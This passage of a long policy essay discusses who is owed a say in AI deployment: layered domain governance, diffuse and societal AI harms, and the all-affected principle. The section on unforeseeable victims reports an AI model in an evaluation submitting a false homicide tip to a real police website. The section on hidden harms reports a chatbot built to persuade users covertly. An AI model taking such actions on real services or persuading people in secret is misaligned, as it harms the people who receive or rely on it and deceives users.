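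OpenAI's study, which came a year later, weakens part of this argument. Participants judged particular answers to particular prompts, which is much easier than judging a word like "respectful". Developers of a universal model can therefore ask concrete questions. But participants still didn't know the setting in which an answer would appear. A reply about chest pain may be good advice for an adult at home but bad advice on a clinic's website, where the reader may assume that a nurse has approved it. No sample of prompts can cover every place businesses will use the model, and some of those businesses don't exist yet.

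So "ceiling" may be too strong a word for the first cause, which laws can change, but it fits the second reasonably well. People can improve a general-purpose model's behaviour without knowing where it will run, but they can't decide in advance whether it should run in their clinic.

### Three layers and a transcription tool

Suresh and colleagues would therefore move much of the participation away from the model. They propose three layers. The *foundation* is the general-purpose model. A *subfloor* sits above it and is shared by everyone who works in one domain, such as healthcare or journalism. It might consist of adapted models, data, audits and rules. A union, a non-profit or a local government could own it. The *surface* is one application in one place.

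Their clearest example is a tool that listens to a medical appointment, transcribes it and drafts the doctor's notes. It has to understand many accents and dialects without introducing medical errors or stereotypes. Patients and doctors must be able to check the notes and refuse to have the tool in the room.

The model's developer is badly placed to deal with this, because it requires knowledge of dialects, medical history and how clinics treat different groups. A single clinic is badly placed too, because it may have too few patients who speak a given dialect to test the tool on, and every other clinic would have to repeat its work.

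At the subfloor, patient organisations would pool their efforts. An organisation in a predominantly Black community might collect recordings of African American Language and identify maternal health as a major area of risk, with Black midwives helping decide what to record and which errors to look for. Another in an Asian-American immigrant community might contribute other accents and identify mental health as a concern. Together they would adapt a shared speech-recognition model and regularly test it for both sets of risks.

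Each clinic would then decide at the surface whether it wants the tool. The staff and patients of the clinic with the jammed telephone line could start from the patient organisations' test results instead of a vendor's demonstration. They might find that the tool works well for most patients but not for those who speak the dialect of one nearby neighbourhood, and reject it or limit its use. If they went ahead, they would test it again with their own patients.

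This arrangement makes it practical again to name and gather participants. It's much easier to list the organisations that represent patients than everyone a general-purpose model affects, and easier to explain a transcription error than a principle of machine behaviour. A subfloor can also put pressure on the developer. In the paper's journalism example, publishers and writers act together through a body such as the NewsGuild, a media workers' union, to demand payment for their work and its removal from training data, instead of each having to bring a separate lawsuit.

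Suresh and colleagues want control to rest with the people closest to the application, but the layers only make those people better informed when they object. It would still take a separate rule, such as a works council's right of agreement, to make the clinic's manager act on their objections.

### What the layers can't reach

The three case studies, one of which covers fraud detection at banks, are hypothetical. Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field and present them as starting points for trials. They give no error rates for a model that patient organisations adapted, and no example of a clinic that rejected a tool because of their tests. A trial could compare such a model with a supplier's standard product on the dialects that the organisations recorded. It should also document who did the work and who paid them, because collecting speech and auditing software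 takes time, and Suresh and colleagues worry about burdening people who are already disadvantaged.

Even a successful trial would leave the foundation's defaults in place. Suppose the general-purpose model tends to describe women's pain in milder words than men's, and the transcription tool uses that model to summarise appointments. The patient organisations may discover this and correct it for clinics. The same tendency could affect an insurer's claim summaries and a lawyer's notes on an injury case, where nobody has looked for it. Each domain would have to find and repair the fault separately, duplicating effort in the way subfloors are meant to prevent. Repairing it once in the foundation would take less work and also help people in domains that have no subfloor.

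Many uses of a general-purpose model belong to no particular domain. In one evening a person may ask a chatbot about a mole on her arm, a letter from her landlord and how to apologise to her sister. Health organisations might have a claim to a say in how it answers the first question, and tenants' groups the second, but it's hard to think of anyone who should govern the third. Because she uses the developer's own chatbot, there is also no organisation, such as a clinic, that could refuse the tool. The company deploys the chatbot by releasing it, and makes that decision alone.

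A subfloor for everyday conversation would have to be very broad. Its members would face the same abstract questions as the teacher, and its organisers would have to choose among millions of potential participants. Suresh and colleagues leave open how to draw the boundaries between domains, and warn that a subfloor as broad as the English language could centralise power again.

The developers' case for broad public input is strongest here. Somebody has to set the defaults, and most people who ask about a mole will presumably never change them. As OpenAI puts it, "the defaults of a model are powerful". The experiment with a public constitution suggests that outsiders can notice things the developer missed, and that acting on their input need not measurably reduce the model's abilities. Participants in OpenAI's study pointed to a better response to hidden suicidal intent. These improvements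 matter to people who will never hear of either exercise, and it would be a mistake to give them up because consultation falls short of shared control.

Developers could also gather broad input much better than they have. They could include people who have never used a chatbot, show participants the wider risks before they choose, let them suggest the questions, and bring the final wording back to them. A company could do all of this and still make the final decisions. If it wanted to share a decision, it could start with a narrow one, for example by promising not to loosen a certain default until a panel agrees.

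OpenAI suggests that it could one day offer several defaults for people with different values. That would help users who disagree, since each could pick one. It would do less for people who are affected by the model but don't use it. When an employer uses the model to read job applications, for example, the employer, not the applicants, picks the default.

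## Which AI harms leave nobody to invite?

An employer that uses a model to read job applications could at least write to the applicants, because it has their addresses. Other people affected by AI are not on any list. Often the harm is diffuse, meaning that it falls on so many people, or on an institution they share, that no victim or small group stands out. Sometimes there is a single victim, but nobody could have predicted who it would be.

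### Harm to a person, a group and a society

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, divides AI harms into individual, collective and societal, according to whose interests they set back, and illustrates each with a biased facial recognition system. If the police stop a Black woman because the system mistook her for a suspect, she suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such wrongs to everyone in a group, in this case the people of colour whom the police scan. These people may not know each other. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, such as living in a society that treats its citizens equally, so it also affects people the system never scans.

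Smuha holds that societal harm goes beyond the sum of the harms to individuals. This is debatable, since a society's interest in equality may be no more than the sum of what its members stand to lose. But the dispute makes little difference to someone deciding whom to invite, because they would have to invite the whole population either way. It matters more that, as Smuha observes, societal harm tends to appear late and to come from a practice that many organisations repeat rather than from one event.

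*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, applies a similar idea to products that break no law. The Board is concerned with small influences that add up over millions of users. For example, a teenager pauses on a video about weight loss. The recommender system treats the pause as interest and shows her more such videos, some more extreme, and less medical advice and fewer recovery stories. Each video may be legal and fairly harmless, but together they change what she thinks is normal.

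Kommerskollegium divides these risks into three overlapping types. Informational risks affect what people see, as when a shopping site promotes misleading reviews. Cognitive risks affect how people judge what they see, as when groups no longer trust the same sources. Behavioural risks affect what people do, as when a stream of limited-time offers gets shoppers used to buying now and paying later. Kommerskollegium calls all three "collective", but they are closer to what Smuha calls societal harm, because they can occur even when nobody can point to a victim.

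Such effects are hard to address under EU law. According to Kommerskollegium, the rules on AI, online platforms and product safety deal mainly with technical faults, illegal content and harm to identifiable individuals. One partial exception is a regulation that recognises that data-driven advertising can influence behaviour at scale, but it covers only political advertising. Another is the Digital Services Act, which puts heavier duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. Kommerskollegium wants regulators to spell out how the Act's rules on systemic risk apply to behavioural influence. Heidi Lund, who wrote the analysis, says in an interview with Kommerskollegium that it is hard to link these effects to a specific actor or breach of the law.

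The size of the effects is less certain than their legality. Kommerskollegium argues that the evidence is stronger than people often admit, and cites a 2012 experiment on political mobilisation with 61 million people. Such an experiment can show that online messages change behaviour, but not that years of lawful recommendations damage a society. Kommerskollegium acknowledges that researchers still debate the size of effects such as filter bubbles. It also expects chatbots to differ from recommender systems. Because chatbots give many users broadly similar answers, they are more likely to present a disputed question as settled than to divide the public into separate bubbles.

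An organiser can't tell from either classification whether an invitation would work. A harm to one family may be impossible to foresee, while an organised group may be ready to speak about a harm to the whole of society. Asking why an invitation would fail is more useful, and there are at least five reasons.

### Nobody could foresee who would be affected

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the cases, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide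 tip"*). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and says the cases found so far have had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for a tip that went into a spam folder. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted police time and raised a family's hopes.

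Anthropic could not have invited that family. Because the pages were random, it could not list the Philadelphia police before the test, let alone the relatives of one murder victim. The relatives became identifiable only when the model picked a case, and by then it was too late to ask them anything.

But Anthropic could have foreseen the kind of people at risk, namely anyone who receives forms through a public website. It could have asked staff at a few tip lines, clinics and benefit offices what problems a false form would cause them, and they would probably have said that a test should stop before the model presses "submit". That rule would protect a family even if nobody knew the family existed.

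People affected by an unforeseen action may not be able to come forward afterwards either. Anthropic didn't name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but it notified each government agency involved. This is a reasonable compromise, but members of the public who rely on those websites can't tell from the report whether any of the cases concerned them.

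### People do not know that they are affected

People often don't notice that an AI system has harmed them, because they can't see how it works or that an organisation is using it. Those who do notice may be unable to prove what caused the harm. Smuha calls these problems the knowledge gap.

Covert persuasion is an extreme case, because the persuader wants people not to notice it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot. The rest used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two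 possible answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is fairly reassuring. A chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. The experiment is better evidence than a lack of known cases, because observers would miss successful covert persuasion. It also counts somewhat against Kommerskollegium's worry about small influences adding up, since two months of them had little total effect. But the experiment covered one policy and one chatbot, not years of recommendations on every subject.

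Even a shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close vote. If the effect were the same among a million users, about 10,000 more of them would end up on the persuader's side. Nobody could identify those 10,000, because people also change their minds for other reasons, and an experiment measures only the average difference between groups.

Outreach can do a lot to inform people who don't know that an AI system affects them. The company that runs a chatbot has an account for each user and could tell them all what the chatbot does in a single message. But a company that persuades people covertly won't send that message, so somebody else needs the power to inspect the system and tell users. Informing users also leaves out other people the system affects. Smuha points out that when one person consents to the use of her data, she may help a company target others who never saw the consent form.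 And if the manipulation changes an election, it affects every citizen, including those who have never used the chatbot.

### Each loss is too small to be worth the effort

People may know about a harm and still have no reason to do anything about it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why this is a particular problem for large groups. Let V be what a group would gain if somebody stopped the harm, F the fraction of that gain that goes to one member, and C the cost of stopping it. A member who considers only her own gain will pay the whole cost herself if

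F × V > C

Kommerskollegium notes that AI makes it easier for firms to tailor prices to each customer's behaviour. Suppose an online shop uses such a system to take an extra €6 a year from each of 2 million customers. Gathering the evidence for a complaint would cost €100,000. A successful complaint would save the customers €12 million a year in total, but a customer who paid for it alone would spend €100,000 to save €6 a year. The shop would lose the full €12 million a year, so it would readily pay for a lawyer.

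The customers could split the cost at 5 cents each. But a customer would save her €6 whether or not she paid, and her 5 cents wouldn't decide whether the complaint went ahead. So customers may not take part even when it costs them almost nothing. Olson concluded that large groups usually fail to organise unless somebody makes members contribute or gives contributors a benefit that others don't get. In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to pay the whole cost, and people notice who isn't helping.

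The shop is a made-up example. Real losses of this size are hard to document because few people have enough at stake to measure them. Smuha calls the legal version of this the threshold problem, in which a person is unlikely to challenge a practice if her own harm looks small compared with what it would take to challenge it.

Olson's argument doesn't explain everyone who turns up at a hearing, because people who wouldn't act to recover €6 will sometimes act against an injustice. The campaigners against facial recognition in Detroit kept coming for years, though the effort probably outweighed any benefit each of them could expect. Olson himself thought his theory offered little insight into philanthropic and religious causes.

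When each person loses only a little, better outreach helps only if it makes taking part easier or more rewarding. A question that takes ten seconds to answer would get some replies, though not very considered ones, and paying everyone to take part would again cost more than the harm. Using organisations that already exist is cheaper. Olson argued that large lobbies survive because people join them for something else, such as insurance or professional services. A consumer association that funds itself by selling product tests could afford to investigate the shop's prices, and an organiser can invite it with one letter.

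### No single deployment causes the harm

AI data centres use the same kinds of memory chips as phones and laptops. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. In August, it forecast a similar rise for 2026, 27.6%, and attributed it to the memory shortage (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*).

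Cheap phones are disappearing fastest. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. It had previously forecast 285 million for that year, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

These two trends are connected, because the average price rises when cheap models vanish, even if no phone gets more expensive. IDC's figures imply an average price of about $455 in 2025. If phones under $200 cost $150 on average, the others must have averaged about $675. If both prices stayed the same and only the number of phones sold in each group changed to match IDC's 2027 forecast, the overall average would be about $576. On this rough estimate, the loss of cheap phones accounts for a little over half of the rise to $682. The price of a typical phone is therefore rising more slowly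 than the headline figure suggests, but somebody with $150 to spend may find nothing she can afford.

It is hard to say who should have asked her. No AI company decided to make phones more expensive, and if one of them cancelled a data centre for her sake, another could buy the memory. The chipmakers decided whom to supply, and the phone makers decided which models to drop. Smuha discusses this as the problem of many hands, which can arise among the parts of an AI system, among the people in an organisation, or among many organisations that use AI. The memory shortage is of the last kind, and most of the organisations involved have never dealt with the phone buyer.

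Outreach can't solve this problem, because the organiser can't do what the participants ask. An AI company could invite a thousand phone buyers and agree with everything they said, but it couldn't lower phone prices alone. The buyers would do better to talk to someone with influence over many data centres or chipmakers, such as a government.

The price rise may not be a harm in Smuha's sense, because she counts only wrongful setbacks to people's interests. Buying a scarce component at the market price is normally fair, and people with cheap phones use AI too. But a government might want to hear from people who are losing access to phones even if no company has wronged them.

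### The neighbours can come to a meeting

The people who live beside a planned data centre are in a much better position. The building has an address, so the company can write to every household nearby. The residents know what noise or a new power line would mean for them, and each has enough at stake to give up an evening for a meeting. The company and the planning authority have not yet made their decision and can still change the plan.

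EU environmental law uses this. Smuha explains that a project likely to have significant effects on the environment must be assessed before the authority decides on it, and that the public takes part in the assessment. Nobody has to prove that the project might harm them personally. The authority must take the comments into account and give reasons for its decision. This is still consultation, but the right people can take part before the decision is made.

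The same data centre also adds to the demand for memory, which affects phone buyers. If the neighbours block it, the company may build in another town and order the same chips. A good meeting with the neighbours can deal fairly with the noise without helping phone buyers, so the company shouldn't present the meeting as proof that it consulted everyone its data centre affects.

### The people are not yet born, or the damage is to an institution

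Smuha compares AI's societal harms with pollution, which can hurt future generations as well as people living now. People who don't exist yet can't be invited, so someone living has to speak for them. That person's interests may conflict with theirs, just as the interests of an employer's existing staff may conflict with those of the people it never hires.

AI can also harm an institution, which can't attend a meeting, though its staff can. Smuha gives the example of public officials who use AI systems to help allocate benefits or detect tax fraud. The designers have to turn the law into software, and their choices often remain invisible. The official who signs the decision may not know enough to check the result, or may not have time because of a large backlog.

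Suppose a benefits office works like this for ten years. Some claimants get wrong decisions, and a few of them appeal. The office also gradually loses the ability to explain and answer for what it does. That loss matters even to people who have never claimed a benefit, because they too depend on officials following the law. An organiser could invite caseworkers and judges, who know the institution well. But they may also want a smaller backlog, and the institution doesn't belong only to them.

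The ten-year decline is hypothetical. Smuha acknowledges that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, and points to existing indices that break the rule of law down into more concrete parts. In the benefits office, somebody could check whether appeals had fallen because decisions had improved or because claimants had given up. Outreach would help, since the claimants can be contacted. But they could only report what had happened to them, and the slow loss of the office's expertise might not show up in any of their cases.

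### When "diffuse" becomes an excuse

An organisation that would rather not consult anyone can call a harm diffuse. This is easier than looking for the people who lose most, which takes time and money, and those people may be angry when the organisation finds them.

*AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes a harm that was widespread and easy to trace to particular people. US authorities had begun using ID.me, a facial identification service, for unemployment benefits, and it failed to recognise a man named Bill Baine. The app offered him a virtual appointment, but for weeks the screen showed the same waiting time of 2 hours and 47 minutes. He went months without benefits until a journalist suggested that his internet connection might be the problem and that he try a library computer in another town.

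Thomas and Bartolo count the public's extra hours on hold, the growth in inequality and the loss of trust in public services among the societal harms. No organiser could invite everybody affected by those. But an office that pays benefits can list the people who stopped receiving them. The number of recipients fell by 40% in the three weeks after the switch. Some of those who dropped off were presumably fraudsters, and it is unclear how many were people like Baine. The authorities could have started to find out by telephoning a few hundred of them. Allegheny County's families were also on file, but they weren't invited.

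Even the phone shortage doesn't affect everyone equally. Gangwar reports that IDC expects Android phones to account for roughly 90% of the fall in sales between 2026 and 2027, while iPhone sales fall by only 2.8%. An organiser could look for charities that hand out cheap phones, or small traders who run their businesses on them.

An organisation that claims it has nobody to invite should therefore have to explain whom it looked for, including which groups lose most, whether they have an organisation, and who has already complained. A benefits office that answered honestly would find people to invite, but Anthropic could have answered honestly before its test and still not have found the family in Philadelphia.

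Thomas and Bartolo also warn that powerful people may misuse the idea of societal harm. For example, a government might silence its critics in the name of protecting society from disinformation. This is another reason to look for particular people who are affected, because they can contradict an official who claims to speak for them.

But looking harder favours groups that are easy to find, and Olson's argument suggests that these will often be small groups with a lot at stake. If a government holds a meeting about memory prices, the phone makers will send an economist, and the woman with $150 probably won't hear about it.

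## Who is owed a say when the affected population has no boundary?

Suppose an American company is deciding whether to release a general-purpose assistant in Portugal, and tries to list everyone the release would affect. The list includes office workers in Lisbon who will use the assistant, translators who may lose clients to it, and job applicants whose letters an employer will feed into it. It also includes Brazilians, who will read Portuguese text the assistant wrote, and phone buyers everywhere, because the data centres need the same memory chips that phones do. The list has no natural end, so the company needs a reason to stop somewhere.

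Before a group can decide anything democratically, somebody has to settle who belongs to it, which political theorists call the boundary problem. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) gives the example of a vote in Stockholm in which many people thought regular commuters from the suburbs should have taken part. A referendum on who may vote doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must first decide who votes in the referendum. Himmelreich, a philosopher who doubts the value of more participation in AI, points out that companies can sell software anywhere, so the society that lives under AI is the whole world.

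### The all-affected principle

The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) quotes a version from the Codex of Justinian, a collection of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". *The Principle of Affected Interests* (Fung, 2013) gives two reasons for accepting the principle. Decision-makers may neglect the interests of affected people who have no influence on the decision, and having some influence over what happens to you is part of running your own life.

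Many credit the political scientist Robert Dahl with the modern version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it had odd results. A city's schools and zoning rules affect different residents, so each decision might need its own electorate. People who pay more tax might claim more influence. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections.

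The principle is also incomplete. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones, and whether a decision must actually, probably or possibly affect someone before that person is owed a say. Robert Goodin showed in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, how much depends on the choice between actual, probable and possible effects.

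### Goodin's argument for including everyone

Goodin started from the natural reading, on which a decision belongs to the people it actually affects. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, retells the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins.
2. Which option wins depends on who takes part.
3. So nobody can know who was entitled to take part until the decision is over.
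4. An organiser needs the list beforehand, and the only way to be sure of missing nobody is to include everyone whom some option could affect.
5. Money and time spent on one option could have gone to another, so some option could affect almost anyone.

Suppose a company has enough engineers to launch in either Portugal or Estonia this year. People in both countries have something at stake before it chooses, so both should take part in the decision. The natural reading of "affected" would include only people in the chosen country, because only their lives change. The engineers could also build a tool for farmers in Kenya instead, which gives Kenyans a stake too.

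An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the last step harder to dismiss. A man is drowning, and you can either save him or buy a candy bar. Buying the candy bar leaves him as he was, but it would be strange to deny that your choice affected him. If it did, then buying a candy bar also affects poor people in South Asia, because you could have sent them the money.

Goodin accepted that the principle leads to "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere", so on his reading it can't draw the boundaries people wanted it to draw. He agreed that this isn't feasible and suggested looking for arrangements that come close. Lagerspetz replies that "close" gives no guidance. If the whole world can't vote on the Portuguese release, it doesn't follow that the European Union should, because the reasons against a world vote may also be reasons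 against a European one.

A vote shared that widely also gives little influence to the people with most to lose. Roughly one person in 800 lives in Portugal, so a random sample of 800 people from around the world would include about one person from there. Goodin thought that including unaffected people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz tests this with 1,000 affected people and a million unaffected ones. Even if the million voted at random, they wouldn't split exactly evenly, and the thousand would lose about one time in six even if they all voted the same way.

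Lagerspetz points out that real voters don't toss coins. They have prejudices, mistaken ideas of their own interests, and opinions about how other people should live. The thousand lose by 501,000 votes to 500,000 if just 50.1% of the million vote against them.

Goodin's later work, *Global democracy* (2010), points to a more modest start. He observes that countries limited rulers' arbitrary power and made rulers accountable well before they adopted one person, one vote. Similarly, even if people around the world can't vote on the Portuguese release, they could still limit what the company may do at its own discretion and add to the people it must answer to.

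### A vote, a voice and being counted

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "say", which covers at least three rights. A person may have a right to vote on a decision, to be consulted about it, or only to have her interests considered. The last right requires decision-makers to take into account how their choice would affect her, even if she never takes part.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of acid rain that starts in the United States and falls on Canada. Canada can negotiate for less pollution or for compensation. If the negotiation is fair and effective, Canadians have arguably had their say without voting in American elections.

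Sometimes affected people shouldn't have a vote at all. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, four men propose to one woman. Her answer may change all their lives, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. Valentini (2024) argues in *Who Should Decide?* that being affected usually matters to *how* someone should decide, and much less to *who* should. The woman should be considerate of the men she turns down, but the choice is hers. There are also limits to how much affected people's interests should count in a decision. A university appointing a lecturer owes every candidate fair treatment, but it shouldn't choose based on who most needs a salary.

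Goodin's conclusion looks much less absurd if it is about whose interests to count. The company can consider Brazilian readers without gathering them or reducing the weight of any Portuguese vote. It can also consider people who aren't born yet, although Lagerspetz holds that someone who speaks for them isn't their representative in the usual sense, because they never authorised anyone.

The weakness of this right is that the company itself counts people's interests. It may misjudge what translators need, or judge correctly and decide that revenue matters more. People who have only this right can't correct the company, so a say is most valuable to those whose interests an outsider would easily get wrong.

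### Drawing a smaller circle

The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, under which only those who must obey a decision are entitled to help make it. Lagerspetz connects it with the historical extension of the vote. During the French Revolution, Olympe de Gouges argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The all-subjected principle avoids Goodin's circle, because a state knows whom its laws bind before it passes them.

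The principle leaves out people whom a decision harms but does not command. When a country's factories pollute its neighbour, the people there breathe the smoke but receive no orders. Similarly, the assistant gives no orders to the translator who loses clients to it. Valentini thinks the principle may also include too many people, because US law forbids everyone on earth to steal on US territory and so, in a sense, commands everyone.

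Another approach gives each affected person influence in proportion to her stake, which would protect the thousand in Lagerspetz's example from the million. Fung calls this a natural reading of the principle. Fung and Gray compare it with parent–teacher associations, which are open to a school's parents and teachers rather than the whole town.

But somebody has to measure the stakes. If they are measured in euros, a law firm that saves €50,000 a year with the assistant would have as much influence as five translators who each lose €10,000, although the firm would hardly notice the money and the translators might have to change careers. Measuring hardship would be fairer, but someone would have to compare the translator's lost clients with an applicant's lost chance of a job, probably before hearing from either. Fung leaves the rules for measuring stakes to another occasion.

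Fung and Gray report Thomas Christiano's point that in markets, the party with more at stake usually has less bargaining power. Someone who needs a wage to pay her rent can't easily refuse a restaurant's job offer, while the restaurant can wait for the next applicant.

One can also limit which interests count. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (Warren, 2024) ties inclusion to people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. A translator's career would plausibly qualify, but a reader's irritation with clumsy AI prose would not.

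### A circle that moves

Fung proposes that a person should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions regularly or deeply affect her important interests. He applies this to companies, charities and public agencies as well as governments. An organisation would keep adjusting whom it includes as its effects change, rather than search for a permanent boundary.

He answers Goodin with the example of two neighbouring towns. As long as neither town's decisions affect the other, each can govern itself. If one starts building power plants whose toxins drift over the border, the other's residents gain a claim to influence the first town's decisions. The list of people owed a say therefore doesn't have to be permanent. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (Owen, 2012) also defends the "actually affected" reading against Goodin's charge of incoherence.

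Fung's reply saves the principle from incoherence, but the neighbours may breathe the toxins before they get any influence. He accepts that organisations will sometimes affect people who have no influence over them, and considers this tolerable if such periods are short. That is reasonable when the assistant gives poor answers about tenancy law, since the company can bring in tenants' groups and correct it, but less so for a translator who has already left the profession. As in service design, repeated adjustment suits only harms that someone can reverse.

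Fung also takes a broad view of influence. In his example, a worker can influence her wages by bargaining with her employer or voting for a politician who raises the minimum wage. She can also benefit without doing anything, because welfare payments make her less dependent on the job or because local opinion favours fair pay. This makes the principle easier to satisfy, since nobody has time to attend meetings at every organisation that affects her. It may make the principle too easy to satisfy, because a company could cite consumer law and public opinion as evidence that it had met its duty without hearing from anyone affected. Fung wants substantial room for active influence and says that influence must pass some threshold to count as democratic, but he doesn't set the threshold.

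There is also little to make organisations adjust. Fung imagines courts or citizens' juries enforcing the principle one day, but admits that for now public opinion enforces it, unevenly. He cites a study in which leaders of international development charities said they ought to answer to the people they help, among others, but that in practice they answered mainly to donors and board members.

### No single rule

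Valentini thinks it is a mistake to look for one principle that settles who should decide, because the answer depends on what an activity is for, which values are at stake, and what is feasible. Democracy is only one possible answer, and it is a good one where it protects things like equality, stability and basic rights.

Part of her evidence is her own experience in 2016, when, as an Italian living in Britain, she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the US presidential election. She thinks the American result affected her more, but her exclusion from the British vote bothered her more. She offers two explanations. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas the United States could not have let the whole world vote. Britain was also unilaterally changing the terms on which she had moved there.

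One person's sense of grievance is weak evidence, and Valentini treats it as provisional. The point about changed terms is still useful for AI. Portuguese newspapers may have put articles online for free because they expected readers to visit their sites. If the assistant summarises the articles and readers stop visiting, the newspapers can complain about the changed terms as well as the lost money.

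Her approach helps less when people disagree about what an activity is for. A university exists to teach and do research, so its staff can argue from that purpose about who should appoint lecturers. A general-purpose assistant has no such settled purpose, because its developer leaves the uses open. If a company is allowed to define the purpose, it can choose one that leaves the decision with the company.

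### People who never recognise what they share

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey asked how affected people become a group at all. He argued that an interaction between two people is private as long as its consequences stay with them, and that a public forms when the consequences affect others so much that people see a need to control those consequences.

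Dewey's example is the blood feud. Revenge for an injury once concerned only the people directly involved. Then friends and relatives joined in, and quarrels lasted for generations. People who had no part in the first injury recognised what feuds were doing to them and set up ways of settling quarrels. He thought a public also needs officials, because the people indirectly affected aren't present when others make the deal.

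Recognition is easy with a feud, because everybody knows who was killed and by which family. Suppose instead that thousands of Portuguese employers use the assistant to sort applications, and it marks down people who took a year off to care for a parent. Each applicant sees only her own rejection and doesn't know that others share her problem, so the applicants form no public, choose no representatives and ask for nothing. Dewey called the public of his day "inchoate" and titled one chapter "The Eclipse of the Public".

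The applicants are still owed something, even if they don't recognize how the AI affects them. Dewey is explaining how a public forms, and if people also had to recognize the consequences to deserve a hearing, a company could avoid its duties by hiding what it does. His account does mean that an invitation to "the public" may come before that public has formed. Somebody first has to let people see the consequences, for instance by requiring employers to tell applicants that they used AI and letting researchers compare results across employers.

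### Five people and one release

The disagreements are easier to see with particular people. The all-subjected column in this table assumes that Portugal's parliament decides whether to permit the release, because the company alone does not command any of the five people.

| Person | All-subjected | Possibly affected (Goodin) | Influence by stake | Regularly or deeply affected (Fung) | Part of a public (Dewey) |
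|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker in Lisbon who uses the assistant daily | Yes | Yes | Small | Yes | Not as a user, because she is a party to the deal |
| Translator in Lisbon who loses most of her clients | Yes | Yes | Large | Yes | Yes, once translators see the common cause |
| Applicant in Porto whom the assistant marks down | Yes | Yes | Large | Yes | Not until she finds out |
| Reader in Brazil who often meets its text | No | Yes | Small | Perhaps | Only if readers notice |
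| Phone buyer in Kenya | No | Yes | Tiny | Probably not, for one release | Only if buyers connect prices with AI |

The table has no column for the natural reading that Goodin rejected, because nobody could fill it in before the release. It also has no column for Valentini's view, because nobody can use that view to list who is owed a say until someone has settled what the release is for.

The all-subjected principle includes the applicant only because she lives in Portugal. It also includes a shepherd there whom the assistant never affects, and it would exclude the applicant if she were applying from Brazil. Fung's test includes her for a better reason, but she can't use her influence if she doesn't know what happened.

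It makes sense to give these people different rights. The company can count the interests of all five. Translators and applicants should also have a voice, because they stand to lose most and know things about their work that the company doesn't. The binding decision could belong to the Portuguese through their parliament. Anna Stilz's criticisms, which Fung and Gray summarise, offer a reason not to share that decision with outsiders. She argues that a group with shared values and priorities loses some of its ability to govern itself if affected outsiders can steer its decisions. Brazilians could still raise objections for the Portuguese to consider.

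### Who should decide inside the company

One recent argument about "democratising AI" applies these principles to the companies themselves. It covers three separate proposals: involving outsiders in research and product design, giving them seats on a company's internal oversight bodies, and giving a democratic state more control over the company.

On the first two, it concludes that companies may legitimately keep their employees as the main decision-makers, because employees share interests and a culture and have to follow management's orders. Outsiders are only affected by the company's decisions, which entitles them to a modest voice but not equal power. Advocates of participation who want outsiders to have only some input are therefore asking for little more than companies already do when they let customers test a product. Those who want outsiders to have equal power must explain why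 outsiders should count as members of the company.

The argument's larger conclusion is that worrying about the boundary distracts from the more important problem that employees who raise ethical objections have little power. Executives often know which choice is ethical but prefer the profitable one. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observed that many of the biggest technology companies were calling for AI to be democratised while cutting the teams that would presumably have organised public participation. The proposed remedy is workplace democracy, which would give employees more power over management. Democratic control by the state would supplement it, because a workforce may also unanimously prefer profit.

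The choice it offers advocates is a fair challenge to vague promises of inclusion, but there is a middle course. Germany's works councils have a binding say in some decisions and only an advisory one in others. A panel of job applicants could likewise have the power to block one use of the assistant without becoming members of the company.

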